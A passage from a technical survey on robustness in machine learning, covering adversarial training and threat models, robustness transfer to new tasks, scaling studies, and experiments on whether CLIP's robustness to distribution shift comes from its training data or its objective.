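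Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, describe how the budget can give the classifier conflicting targets. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 1.5 budgets apart, the picture halfway between them is within one budget of both, so training requires the classifier to label it both "cat" and "dog". Such conflicts are one reason adversarially trained networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered inputs.

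### Attacks outside the threat model

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack at a time and tested each against four. The last column gives the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
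| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

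The network trained against ℓ∞ changes keeps 49.0% accuracy under that attack, but only 19.2% under ℓ2 and 4.8% under warping. It also resists recolouring, possibly because a mild recolouring changes each pixel only slightly and so partly falls within the set of ℓ∞ changes it was trained against. But a network trained against recolouring gets only 8.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack.

Training against all four kinds of attack raises the score in the last column to 21.4%, but the network does worse on each attack than the specialist for that attack. Under ℓ∞, for example, it scores 25.7%, while the specialist scores 49.0%. Training also takes about four times as long, and someone still has to list the attacks.

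For the last row, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the distance between pixels with a distance between the internal activations of an image network:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

where φ(*x*) collects the normalised activations from several layers. They trained against all changes within a fixed distance of this kind and against none of the four attacks specifically. The result was the best score under all four attacks together, at a heavy cost in ordinary accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks, perceptual training reached 32.5%, while the best alternative reached 12.3%.

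The perceptual threat model relies on knowledge about human vision. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of whether two images looked different, and the activation distance had a correlation of 0.94 with those judgements. They suggest extending the method to sound and text, which would require a distance that matches human hearing or reading. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a protein sequence or a table. The defence is also vulnerable to attacks within the perceptual threat model, the strongest of which reduced the accuracy of even the most resistant networks to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet classes.

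Four or five attacks are a short list, and researchers can tune a defence to them once they are known. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore proposed a benchmark of six attacks that nobody should train on. These use the ℓ1 norm, elastic warping, JPEG compression, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. For each attack *A*, a network's score is

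$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths of the attack, and the denominator is the sum of the best accuracies achieved by networks trained against that attack. A score of 50 therefore means the network is half as robust as the best networks trained against the attack.

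An undefended network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks, and the best network trained under ℓ2 averaged 50.7. Training under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Adversarial training therefore transfers to attacks not used in training, but networks specialized for a particular attack still score much higher against it.

Training against a stronger version of one attack can make a model less robust to attacks not used in training. When Kang and colleagues quadrupled a moderate ℓ∞ training budget, the score under ℓ∞ attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score under unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

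Methods that use no attacks in training also helped somewhat. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Pretraining on about a billion images raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are much smaller than the gain from ℓ2 training, but ℓ2 training lowered its network's ordinary accuracy from 86.7% to 76.8%.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

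Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when training against one threat model *S* protects against a larger one, *T*. They split the network into an encoder *h* and a classifier on top, and define the encoder's variation under *T* as

$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\Big]$$

that is, the largest distance between the representations of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. They then prove that

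$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

where *L*_T and *L*_S are the worst-case losses under the two threat models, σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the representation, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The reason is fairly simple. The worst input in *S* also belongs to *T*, so its representation cannot be further from that of the worst input in *T* than the variation allows, and the two losses cannot differ by much more.

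The defender doesn't know *T* and can only measure the variation under *S*, so Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation under *T* given the variation under *S* for every encoder under consideration. Such a rule is easy to find for a linear encoder and an ℓ2 budget, because doubling the budget exactly doubles the variation. No rule exists if, for example, *S* contains only the unaltered input, as in ordinary training, because the variation under *S* is then always zero and gives no information about *T*.

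Whether deep networks have a useful expansion function is an open question. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks, and in each case a linear function with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under the larger threat model. But the measurements cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2, not warping or recolouring, and the pattern may not hold for other networks. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss under a new attack.

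The bound suggests adding the variation under *S* to the training loss as a penalty. For a small network trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a combination of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. The penalty worked better when combined with perceptual training. With a small perceptual budget, accuracy under the four attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. The penalty's weight ranged from 0.05 to 1 across the experiments, and a defender would have to choose it without seeing the attack.

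### Changes to the representation instead of the input

Latent adversarial training avoids describing input changes altogether. It applies the worst-case change to the representation inside the network:

$$\min_{g,h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x)+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

Here *h* is the part of the network before the chosen layer and *g* is the part after it. The method is attractive when developers cannot predict how a model will fail, because they do not need to identify or construct the inputs that cause the failure.

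The method still has a threat model, which assumes that whatever triggers the failure moves the representation at the chosen layer by no more than ε. If warping a photograph moves the representation much further, as a high variation in the sense of Dai and colleagues would indicate, training on nearby points doesn't guarantee robustness to the warp. The budget ε also has to grow with the representation, as the multiplicative noise in Noisy Feature Mixup does, or the encoder could make the perturbations negligible by scaling up its outputs. The method requires less knowledge of the failure, but someone still has to choose the layer, the norm and the budget.

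### Transfer to new tasks

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ordinary training, so developers would like to do it once and reuse the encoder. Robust encoders are good starting points for new tasks even when nobody attacks them. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* takes networks trained on ImageNet, with and without an ℓ2 threat model, and compares them on 12 other image datasets. With a frozen encoder, the best robust network was more accurate than the standard one on 11 datasets, including CIFAR-100, where it reached 81.1% compared with 60.1%. When the whole network was fine-tuned, it was ahead on 10, mostly by about a point. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself, and the researchers do not know exactly why these networks transfer better.

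Those results concern ordinary accuracy. For robustness itself, Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any later task on the same kind of inputs. Their encoder is random, so an input *x* gives a distribution *p*(*z*|*x*) over representations, and a classifier turns a draw *z* into a prediction. If the classifier's loss never exceeds a constant *M*, then

$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \frac{M}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]}$$

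KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The last term measures how much an attack can change the representation.

The proof bounds the loss on the attacked input using the loss on the clean one. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss over draws of *z*. When the attack replaces *p*(*z*|*x*) with *p*(*z*|*x*′), the average of a quantity between 0 and *M* changes by at most *M* times the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event). By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of KL/2. Taking the worst *x*′ for each input and averaging over inputs gives the bound.

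With *M* = 3, an average worst-case divergence of 0.02 adds at most 0.3 to the loss. At a divergence of 2, the added term reaches 3, the maximum possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. The loss is limited to *M* only if the classifier gives every class a probability of at least e⁻ᴹ. With 1,000 classes, this requires an *M* of at least 6.9, which weakens the bound.

The divergence term contains no labels, so Nguyen and colleagues minimise it together with the SimCLR loss during pretraining. The encoder is random because a deterministic one could make its representations appear stable by shrinking all of them, and the classifier could undo this with larger weights. With Gaussian noise of a fixed size, shrinking the outputs makes different inputs harder to tell apart, which raises the clean loss.

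| Training on CIFAR-10 | All labels: no attack | All labels: ℓ∞ | 1,000 labels: no attack | 1,000 labels: ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.6% |
| SimCLR + divergence term | 82.3% | 42.6% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 81.6% | 44.5% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

Adversarial training for the specific task remains slightly more robust when all the labels are used. The pretrained encoder is far better with 1,000 labels, although its classifier was never trained on attacked images. However, these experiments used a single type of attack, which can be misleading when gradients are obfuscated, as results for bottleneck networks have shown.

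The bound also covers fewer cases than "any task" suggests. What is predicted can change, but the inputs must come from the same distribution as in pretraining, and the attacker must stay within the same set *A*(*x*). In the experiments, pretraining and the later task used the same dataset.

### Speech encoders

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether robustness transfers to different datasets. It uses three large speech encoders and four tasks: recognising keywords and a speaker's intent, identity and emotion. For each task, a linear classifier uses a weighted mixture of the encoder's layers. The weights are unknown during robust training, so stabilising only the last layer is not enough.

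Mousavi and colleagues relied on the fact that an attack cannot change the prediction if it moves the mixed representation by less than the distance to the classifier's nearest decision boundary. Since the mixture weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the mixture can never move further than the layer that moves most. In the first stage, they therefore trained each encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled speech to limit the movement of its least stable layers and to keep its representations of clean speech close to the original ones. In the second stage, which uses only clean examples of the new task, they moved the classifier's boundaries further from the data.

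On average across all 12 pairs of encoder and task, the first stage raised accuracy under attack by 46.4 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.1. The second stage raised accuracy under attack by another 4.0 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by another 1.1. The table shows accuracy under attack for one encoder, Wav2Vec2.

| Training | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
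| Ordinary | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Stable last layer | 38.2% | 36.1% | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| Stable layers (first stage) | 62.2% | 61.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| Both stages | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |
| Adversarial training for each task | 82.9% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 38.7% |

Adversarial training for each task still does better, by 12.6 points on average, but it takes 10.7 hours per task on one graphics card. The first stage takes 18.9 hours but runs only once, and the second takes 0.37 hours per task, so reusing the first stage takes less total time when there are two or more tasks.

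An ablation by Mousavi and colleagues confirms the concern about shrinking representations. When they dropped the requirement that the encoder stay close to the original, attacks moved the representation even less, but accuracy fell by 30.3 points under attack and by 18.7 points without one. The encoder had become stable partly by losing information.

The evaluation is fairly demanding, since it counts an answer as correct only if it stays correct under four attacks, two of them designed for this defence. The results are good evidence that robustness transfers to new tasks and recordings. They don't show whether it transfers to new threat models, because training and testing both limit the added sound to 30 decibels below the speech (about 3% of its amplitude). The methods ranked the same at limits from 24 to 36 decibels, but no test changed the speech in another way, such as by stretching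 it or adding an echo.

### A theory of robust pretraining

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves for a simplified case that robustness can transfer fully to unseen tasks. The model is a transformer with linear attention that learns in context, meaning that it receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and its weights stay fixed. In each task, an input with label *y* = ±1 has the form

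$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

All tasks share the mean μ and the covariance Σ, but the rotation *U* differs from task to task. The attacker can change the input by a limited ℓ2 distance.

Kumano shows that the most robust classifier possible weights the features by (Σ + τ*I*)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attack budget. If the features are independent, feature *i* gets the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where μᵢ is its mean and λᵢ is its variance. In an invented example, feature A has mean 1 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. An attack budget of about 0.51 then corresponds to τ = 1.

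| Classifier | Weight of A | Weight of B | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 1 | 10 | 92.1% | 1.4% |
| Best under attack | 0.50 | 0.10 | 84.6% | 69.1% |

The two features are equally informative, but B is so small that an attacker can easily reverse it. The robust classifier nearly ignores B and is less accurate when there is no attack.

After adversarial pretraining on *T* tasks, the transformer's error on a new task with *N* clean examples exceeds the lowest possible robust error by an amount of the order

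$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Roughly, the transformer learns during pretraining how much to discount small features, then uses the examples to find where the features lie in the new task. An ordinarily trained transformer falls short of the optimum by a fixed amount even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the best directions are the same with and without an attacker, as they are when all features have the same variance.

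The proof requires the attack budget to be smaller than the length of μ, the loss to be smooth and convex, and the transformer to have at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the informative features. It also assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which Kumano proves for gradient-based training only in a two-layer case. The most restrictive assumption is that all tasks share μ and Σ, which lets pretraining learn the right amount of caution in advance. If feature B were large in a new task, the same caution would be misplaced.

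Small experiments with more realistic transformers suggest the same conclusion. Adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% on pairs of object classes from the Caltech-256 image collection that were absent from pretraining, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. As in the speech study, these experiments tested new tasks under the same threat model used in pretraining.

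### Scale

Larger models and more data might close the remaining gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10 under the usual ℓ∞ budget. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and fitted the loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

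where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of images. *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the images, and *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. With the fitted law as a guide, they trained a network that reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with about 71% for the previous record. Its ordinary accuracy was 93.68%.

The law also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. These estimates extrapolate from runs a billion times smaller, of around 10²¹ operations. They also assume the training method stays the same, so although they are a good reason to look for better methods, they are a poor guide to what those methods could achieve.

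The predicted ceiling can be explained by attacks that change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, the average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Three researchers are a small sample, but the result undermines the threat model's assumption that changes within the budget never alter the correct answer, even for photographs, where researchers have used this budget for years.

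Published results from 2026 show no large jump since then. In April, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models and called the best one, with 70.69% robust accuracy, state of the art, although Bartoldson and colleagues' network had scored higher two years earlier. *Auto-ART* also tests models under several norms, because a single norm can hide their worst failures. In June, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reported that an add-on component for existing networks raised the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by 4.99%, again with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

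## Does robustness come from the training objective or from the data?

On the DomainBed datasets, switching to CLIP raised accuracy far more than adding an objective designed for stability. According to Fang and colleagues, CLIP also loses only about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, half as much as most ImageNet models. Researchers disagree about the reason, because CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in both its objective and its data.

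CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder. Its loss resembles SimCLR's, except that the second view of an image is its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. This method, called zero-shot classification, requires no labelled examples of the classes. An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns from about 1.2 million images that people sorted into classes, while CLIP learned from 400 million images with whatever text accompanied them.

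### Objectives that keep more of the input

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues added a second task to ordinary supervised training, in which the network predicted whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This made the network more resistant to corruptions, attacks and wrong training labels. The rotation task needs no extra annotation, but it assumes that pictures have an upright position, which is true of most photographs of animals and cars but not of tissue slides or views from above.

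*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general argument that robustness comes from the objective. If two features predict the label equally well, a network trained with labels can learn only one of them. Training a network to represent the input itself encourages it to learn both.

One experiment tested this on images that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph. In the training data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 always appears with a plane. In the shifted data, the pairs are random. Eight encoders were trained on the correlated images with the same augmentations, then frozen. For each encoder, one linear classifier was then trained on the correlated images and another on a small number of shifted ones. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data, where guessing gives 50%.

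| Encoder's training | Digit, classifier from shifted data | Photograph, classifier from shifted data | Photograph, classifier from correlated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 97.7% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Reconstructing the input (mean of four methods) | 99.8% | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Matching views (mean of three methods) | 99.8% | 86.1% | 51.3% |

Since the images were the same for every encoder, the large differences in the third column must come from the objective. The encoder trained with labels kept almost no information about the photograph that a linear classifier could use. In the last column, however, all the classifiers trained on correlated images did about as well as guessing. They relied on the digit even when the encoder had kept information about the photograph. A better objective preserved the useful feature, but the classifier used it only when it was trained on labelled data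 without the correlation.

Shi and colleagues found the same ranking on tissue slides and satellite images when they selected the training data so that the label correlated strongly with the source. These deliberately extreme cases show that the objective can matter a great deal when the training data contain a perfect shortcut, but not how much it matters for a model trained on varied web images.

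### Captions as augmentations

Ruan and colleagues explain CLIP's robustness by treating the caption as an augmentation. Call the augmented version *A*. It has to keep the information needed for the task, and they also want it to hide the environment, which they define as

$$\{p(A \mid x) : x \in \mathrm{supp}(p_{X \mid d})\} = \{p(A \mid x) : x \in \mathcal{X}\} \quad \text{for every environment } d$$

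Every environment must be able to produce the same set of augmented versions. Recolouring fails this condition because a recoloured sketch is still recognisably a sketch. Captions come much closer to meeting it, since people may write "my dog asleep" under a photograph or a drawing, but some captions mention that the picture is a sketch.

They prove that if the condition holds, one can find an optimal representation without labels. The encoder has to keep as much information about *A* as possible, and its representations have to take the same set of values in every environment. They suggest that the soundtrack of a video could play the same role as a caption.

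This argument supports CLIP's objective, but it also requires training data from every environment. To handle sketches, for example, the encoder must be trained on captioned sketches, because captions can teach it that a drawn dog and a photographed dog belong together only if the training data includes drawn dogs. The theory therefore does not predict that captions would make a model robust to a style absent from its training data.

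### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness, meaning a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on unshifted data predicts, and concluded that the distribution of training images explains nearly all of it.

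"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" ruled out the number of training images as the source of CLIP's robustness, because earlier studies had found that training on random subsets of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test whether the captions were the source, the paper recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images and compared a network trained on the images with this text to one trained on the same images with class labels. Both networks followed the same trend line on most of the shifted tests, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's own trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

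Another experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection. A CLIP model trained on them reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted data. Fang and colleagues also trained a SimCLR encoder on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This model reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with effective robustness similar to CLIP's. It used far less language, though its labels still came from text that people had written.

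Contrastive losses did not explain the robustness either, because SimCLR and related methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

For example, suppose a standard model has 60% ordinary accuracy and 40% shifted accuracy, and lies exactly on the trend line. If we damage it so that it guesses at random among 1,000 classes half of the time, its accuracies fall to about 30% and 20%. On the logit scale, the line predicts 16% shifted accuracy for a model with 30% ordinary accuracy, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of 4 points. Relative robustness, the second measure of Taori and colleagues, detects such cases.

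These experiments are good evidence that captions and contrastive losses are not enough on their own to produce robustness. They are weaker evidence that diversity causes it, because Fang and colleagues compared images from ImageNet and Flickr, which differ in other ways besides diversity.

### Mixing and matching data sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the picture agency Shutterstock and LAION, by training CLIP models with the same image architecture on each. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave about the same trend line. On the other tests, the best source varied. Shutterstock was best for sketches, and Reddit was best for the oddly placed household objects of ObjectNet. Wikipedia, despite its careful curation, did not consistently beat sources with little filtering.

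Variety in the training data does not seem to explain robustness, because a mixture of two sources was less robust than the better source alone. A model trained on 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million LAION images had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source, and using all 30 million images did not change this. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions, the trend line moved smoothly from that of one source to that of the other. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave nearly the same line as training one model on an equal mixture, so developers can estimate the effect of a mixture without training on it.

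These results suggest that effective robustness depends on the share of training data that helps with a particular shift. Adding a second source with a smaller share of helpful images lowers the overall share. A mixture may still be better when the shift is not known in advance, because it avoids the weakest result on each test.

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, compared captions and labels at higher accuracy. They built JANuS, a collection of up to 2.4 million images in 100 classes, each with a label and a caption, and trained the same image network on either the labels or the captions. Captions gave no advantage at any dataset size, and labels worked better with about half a million images or more. The network trained with labels on 2.4 million images was about as robust and accurate on these classes as a CLIP model of the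 same architecture trained on 400 million.

That comparison favours the smaller model, because all its training images come from the 100 classes in the test. The same problem affects another result. A network trained on about 1.2 million JANuS images averaged 65.5% on shifted data, compared with 50.5% for one trained on a similar number of ImageNet images, although the JANuS network was less accurate on unshifted data (90.8% against 95.6%). The JANuS images came from several sources, but they also included many more examples of each tested class.

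Feuer and colleagues also give evidence that robustness depends on more than data. They compared VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with VOLO, a newer transformer, both trained on ImageNet alone. Averaged over three sets of classes, accuracy on sketches was 55.0% for VOLO and 25.1% for VGG-16. They note that this gain was not proportional to the difference in ordinary accuracy. Above 400 million training images, their limited evidence slightly favours captions over labels, but the largest models trained with captions also had twice as much data as the largest trained with labels.

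### Removing drawings from the web data

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether CLIP handles drawings because it was trained on drawings. Earlier work had removed from the training data web images nearly identical to test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, graphics and other pictures with simplified textures.

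To remove renditions more thoroughly, they labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a group belonged there, and discarded doubtful cases. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each:

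| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Across dataset sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that, without renditions in its training data, CLIP generalises to them about as poorly as ImageNet models do.

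The photographs-only model had captions, a contrastive loss and 57 million images, but these were not enough to make it robust to a new style. This agrees with the data requirement in Ruan and colleagues' theory. The theory may still explain how CLIP uses captioned drawings when its training data includes them.

Photographs helped somewhat with drawings, since models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web data. Removing drawings therefore took away CLIP's advantage on drawings but left the one on unusual photographs. That remaining advantage might also come from familiarity, since web photographs include many odd angles and backgrounds, but this experiment did not test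 that.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make an existing CLIP model forget certain styles instead of retraining it from scratch. They trained it until an added classifier could not tell its representations of images from DomainNet, a dataset with six styles, apart from its representations of random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a control model that had the same extra training without the forgetting. This is weak support for the rendition-removal result, because accuracy on DomainNet photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate set of sketches, fell by only 0.8 points. The procedure seems to have damaged the model's knowledge of DomainNet more than its general ability to recognize sketches.

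They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. Accuracy was lower on datasets that differed more from ImageNet (correlation −0.76). But this measure of difference combined the images' appearance with the unfamiliarity of the class names. Difference in appearance alone had a correlation of only −0.10 with accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that changes in visual style reduce accuracy.

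### LAION-C

LAION-C is a fairer test for web-trained models because Li and colleagues designed its six distortions to be rare on the web. The distortions replace parts of an image with other pictures of similar colour (mosaic), shift sections sideways (glitch), redraw the image as short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or small patches of other pictures (stickers), or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each has five severity levels, and the model must choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

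LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections. LAION-C's distorted images still contain enough information to solve most of the task. After fine-tuning on these same distortions, a large network's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

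| Model or observer | ImageNet, undamaged | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (masked prediction) | 89.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Large transformer, OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 22.4% |
| Base transformer, CLIP on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 19.2% |
| Base transformer, labels for about 21,000 classes | 85.5% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
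| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 42.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| Best human | – | 55.2% | 58.0% | 35.7% |
| Average human | – | 47.0% | 50.8% | 29.1% |

The two base transformers have almost the same accuracy on undamaged images, but the one trained with labels scores 10.7 points higher on LAION-C than the one pretrained on captioned web images. The models also differ in how finely they divide the image, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows that pretraining on captioned web images does not automatically give an advantage on unfamiliar distortions.

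The sticker results offer some support for the view that robustness comes from the training objective. Of the 16 image networks for which Li and colleagues list detailed scores, the four trained by masked prediction scored between 34.6% and 53.4%, and the others scored at most 24.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that masked prediction may prepare a network for covered images, which is plausible because masked prediction hides patches of the image during training. But two of the four, from the BEiT family, scored below 12% on geometric shapes, which also cover the image. The benefit may therefore depend on how closely the covering resembles the training task, much as augmentations help more when they resemble the test corruptions.

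EVA-G beat the best human on average, though people remained slightly ahead on mosaics and glitches. Both general-purpose models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. A high score also does not necessarily mean that a model recognises the object. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the visible background. Models and people also made rather different mistakes. The best networks handle unfamiliar distortions well, but they may rely on shortcuts that would fail if the background were misleading.

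### DINOv3's gains without captions

Captions do not seem to be necessary for robustness. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on ordinary ImageNet images for each encoder they compared, then tested it on shifted images. Of the encoders that learn from images alone, DINOv2 was well behind those trained with captions, but DINOv3 largely closed the gap.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Corruption error (lower is better) |
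|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder (captions) | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 22.7 |

DINOv3 scores 10 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R and almost 13 points higher on ObjectNet, but only 1.1 points higher in ordinary accuracy. It comes within about a point of the caption-trained Perception Encoder on both tests and does better on corrupted images. A model can therefore reach this level of robustness without captions, at least when the classifier on top can learn from labels.

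The role of the data is harder to determine. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to group similar images into 200 million clusters, and grouped those into larger clusters over four more rounds, ending with 25,000. They then sampled evenly across this hierarchy so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They mixed the resulting 1,689 million images with the retrieved images and public datasets.

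Web-DINO, which has about as many weights as DINOv3 but was trained on uncurated data, does much worse on every test in the table. This suggests that size alone does not explain DINOv3's gains. However, in shorter training runs that varied only the data, curation raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.5 points, from 70.3% with unselected images to 72.8% with the final mixture. That is much less than the gap between DINOv3 and either of the other two models, and the model trained on unselected images already beat DINOv2. Much of the improvement probably comes from the larger model, the longer training and other changes to the method. On ImageNet-R, familiarity may again play a part, since billions of public posts are likely to include many drawings.

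### Architecture, objective and data in other fields

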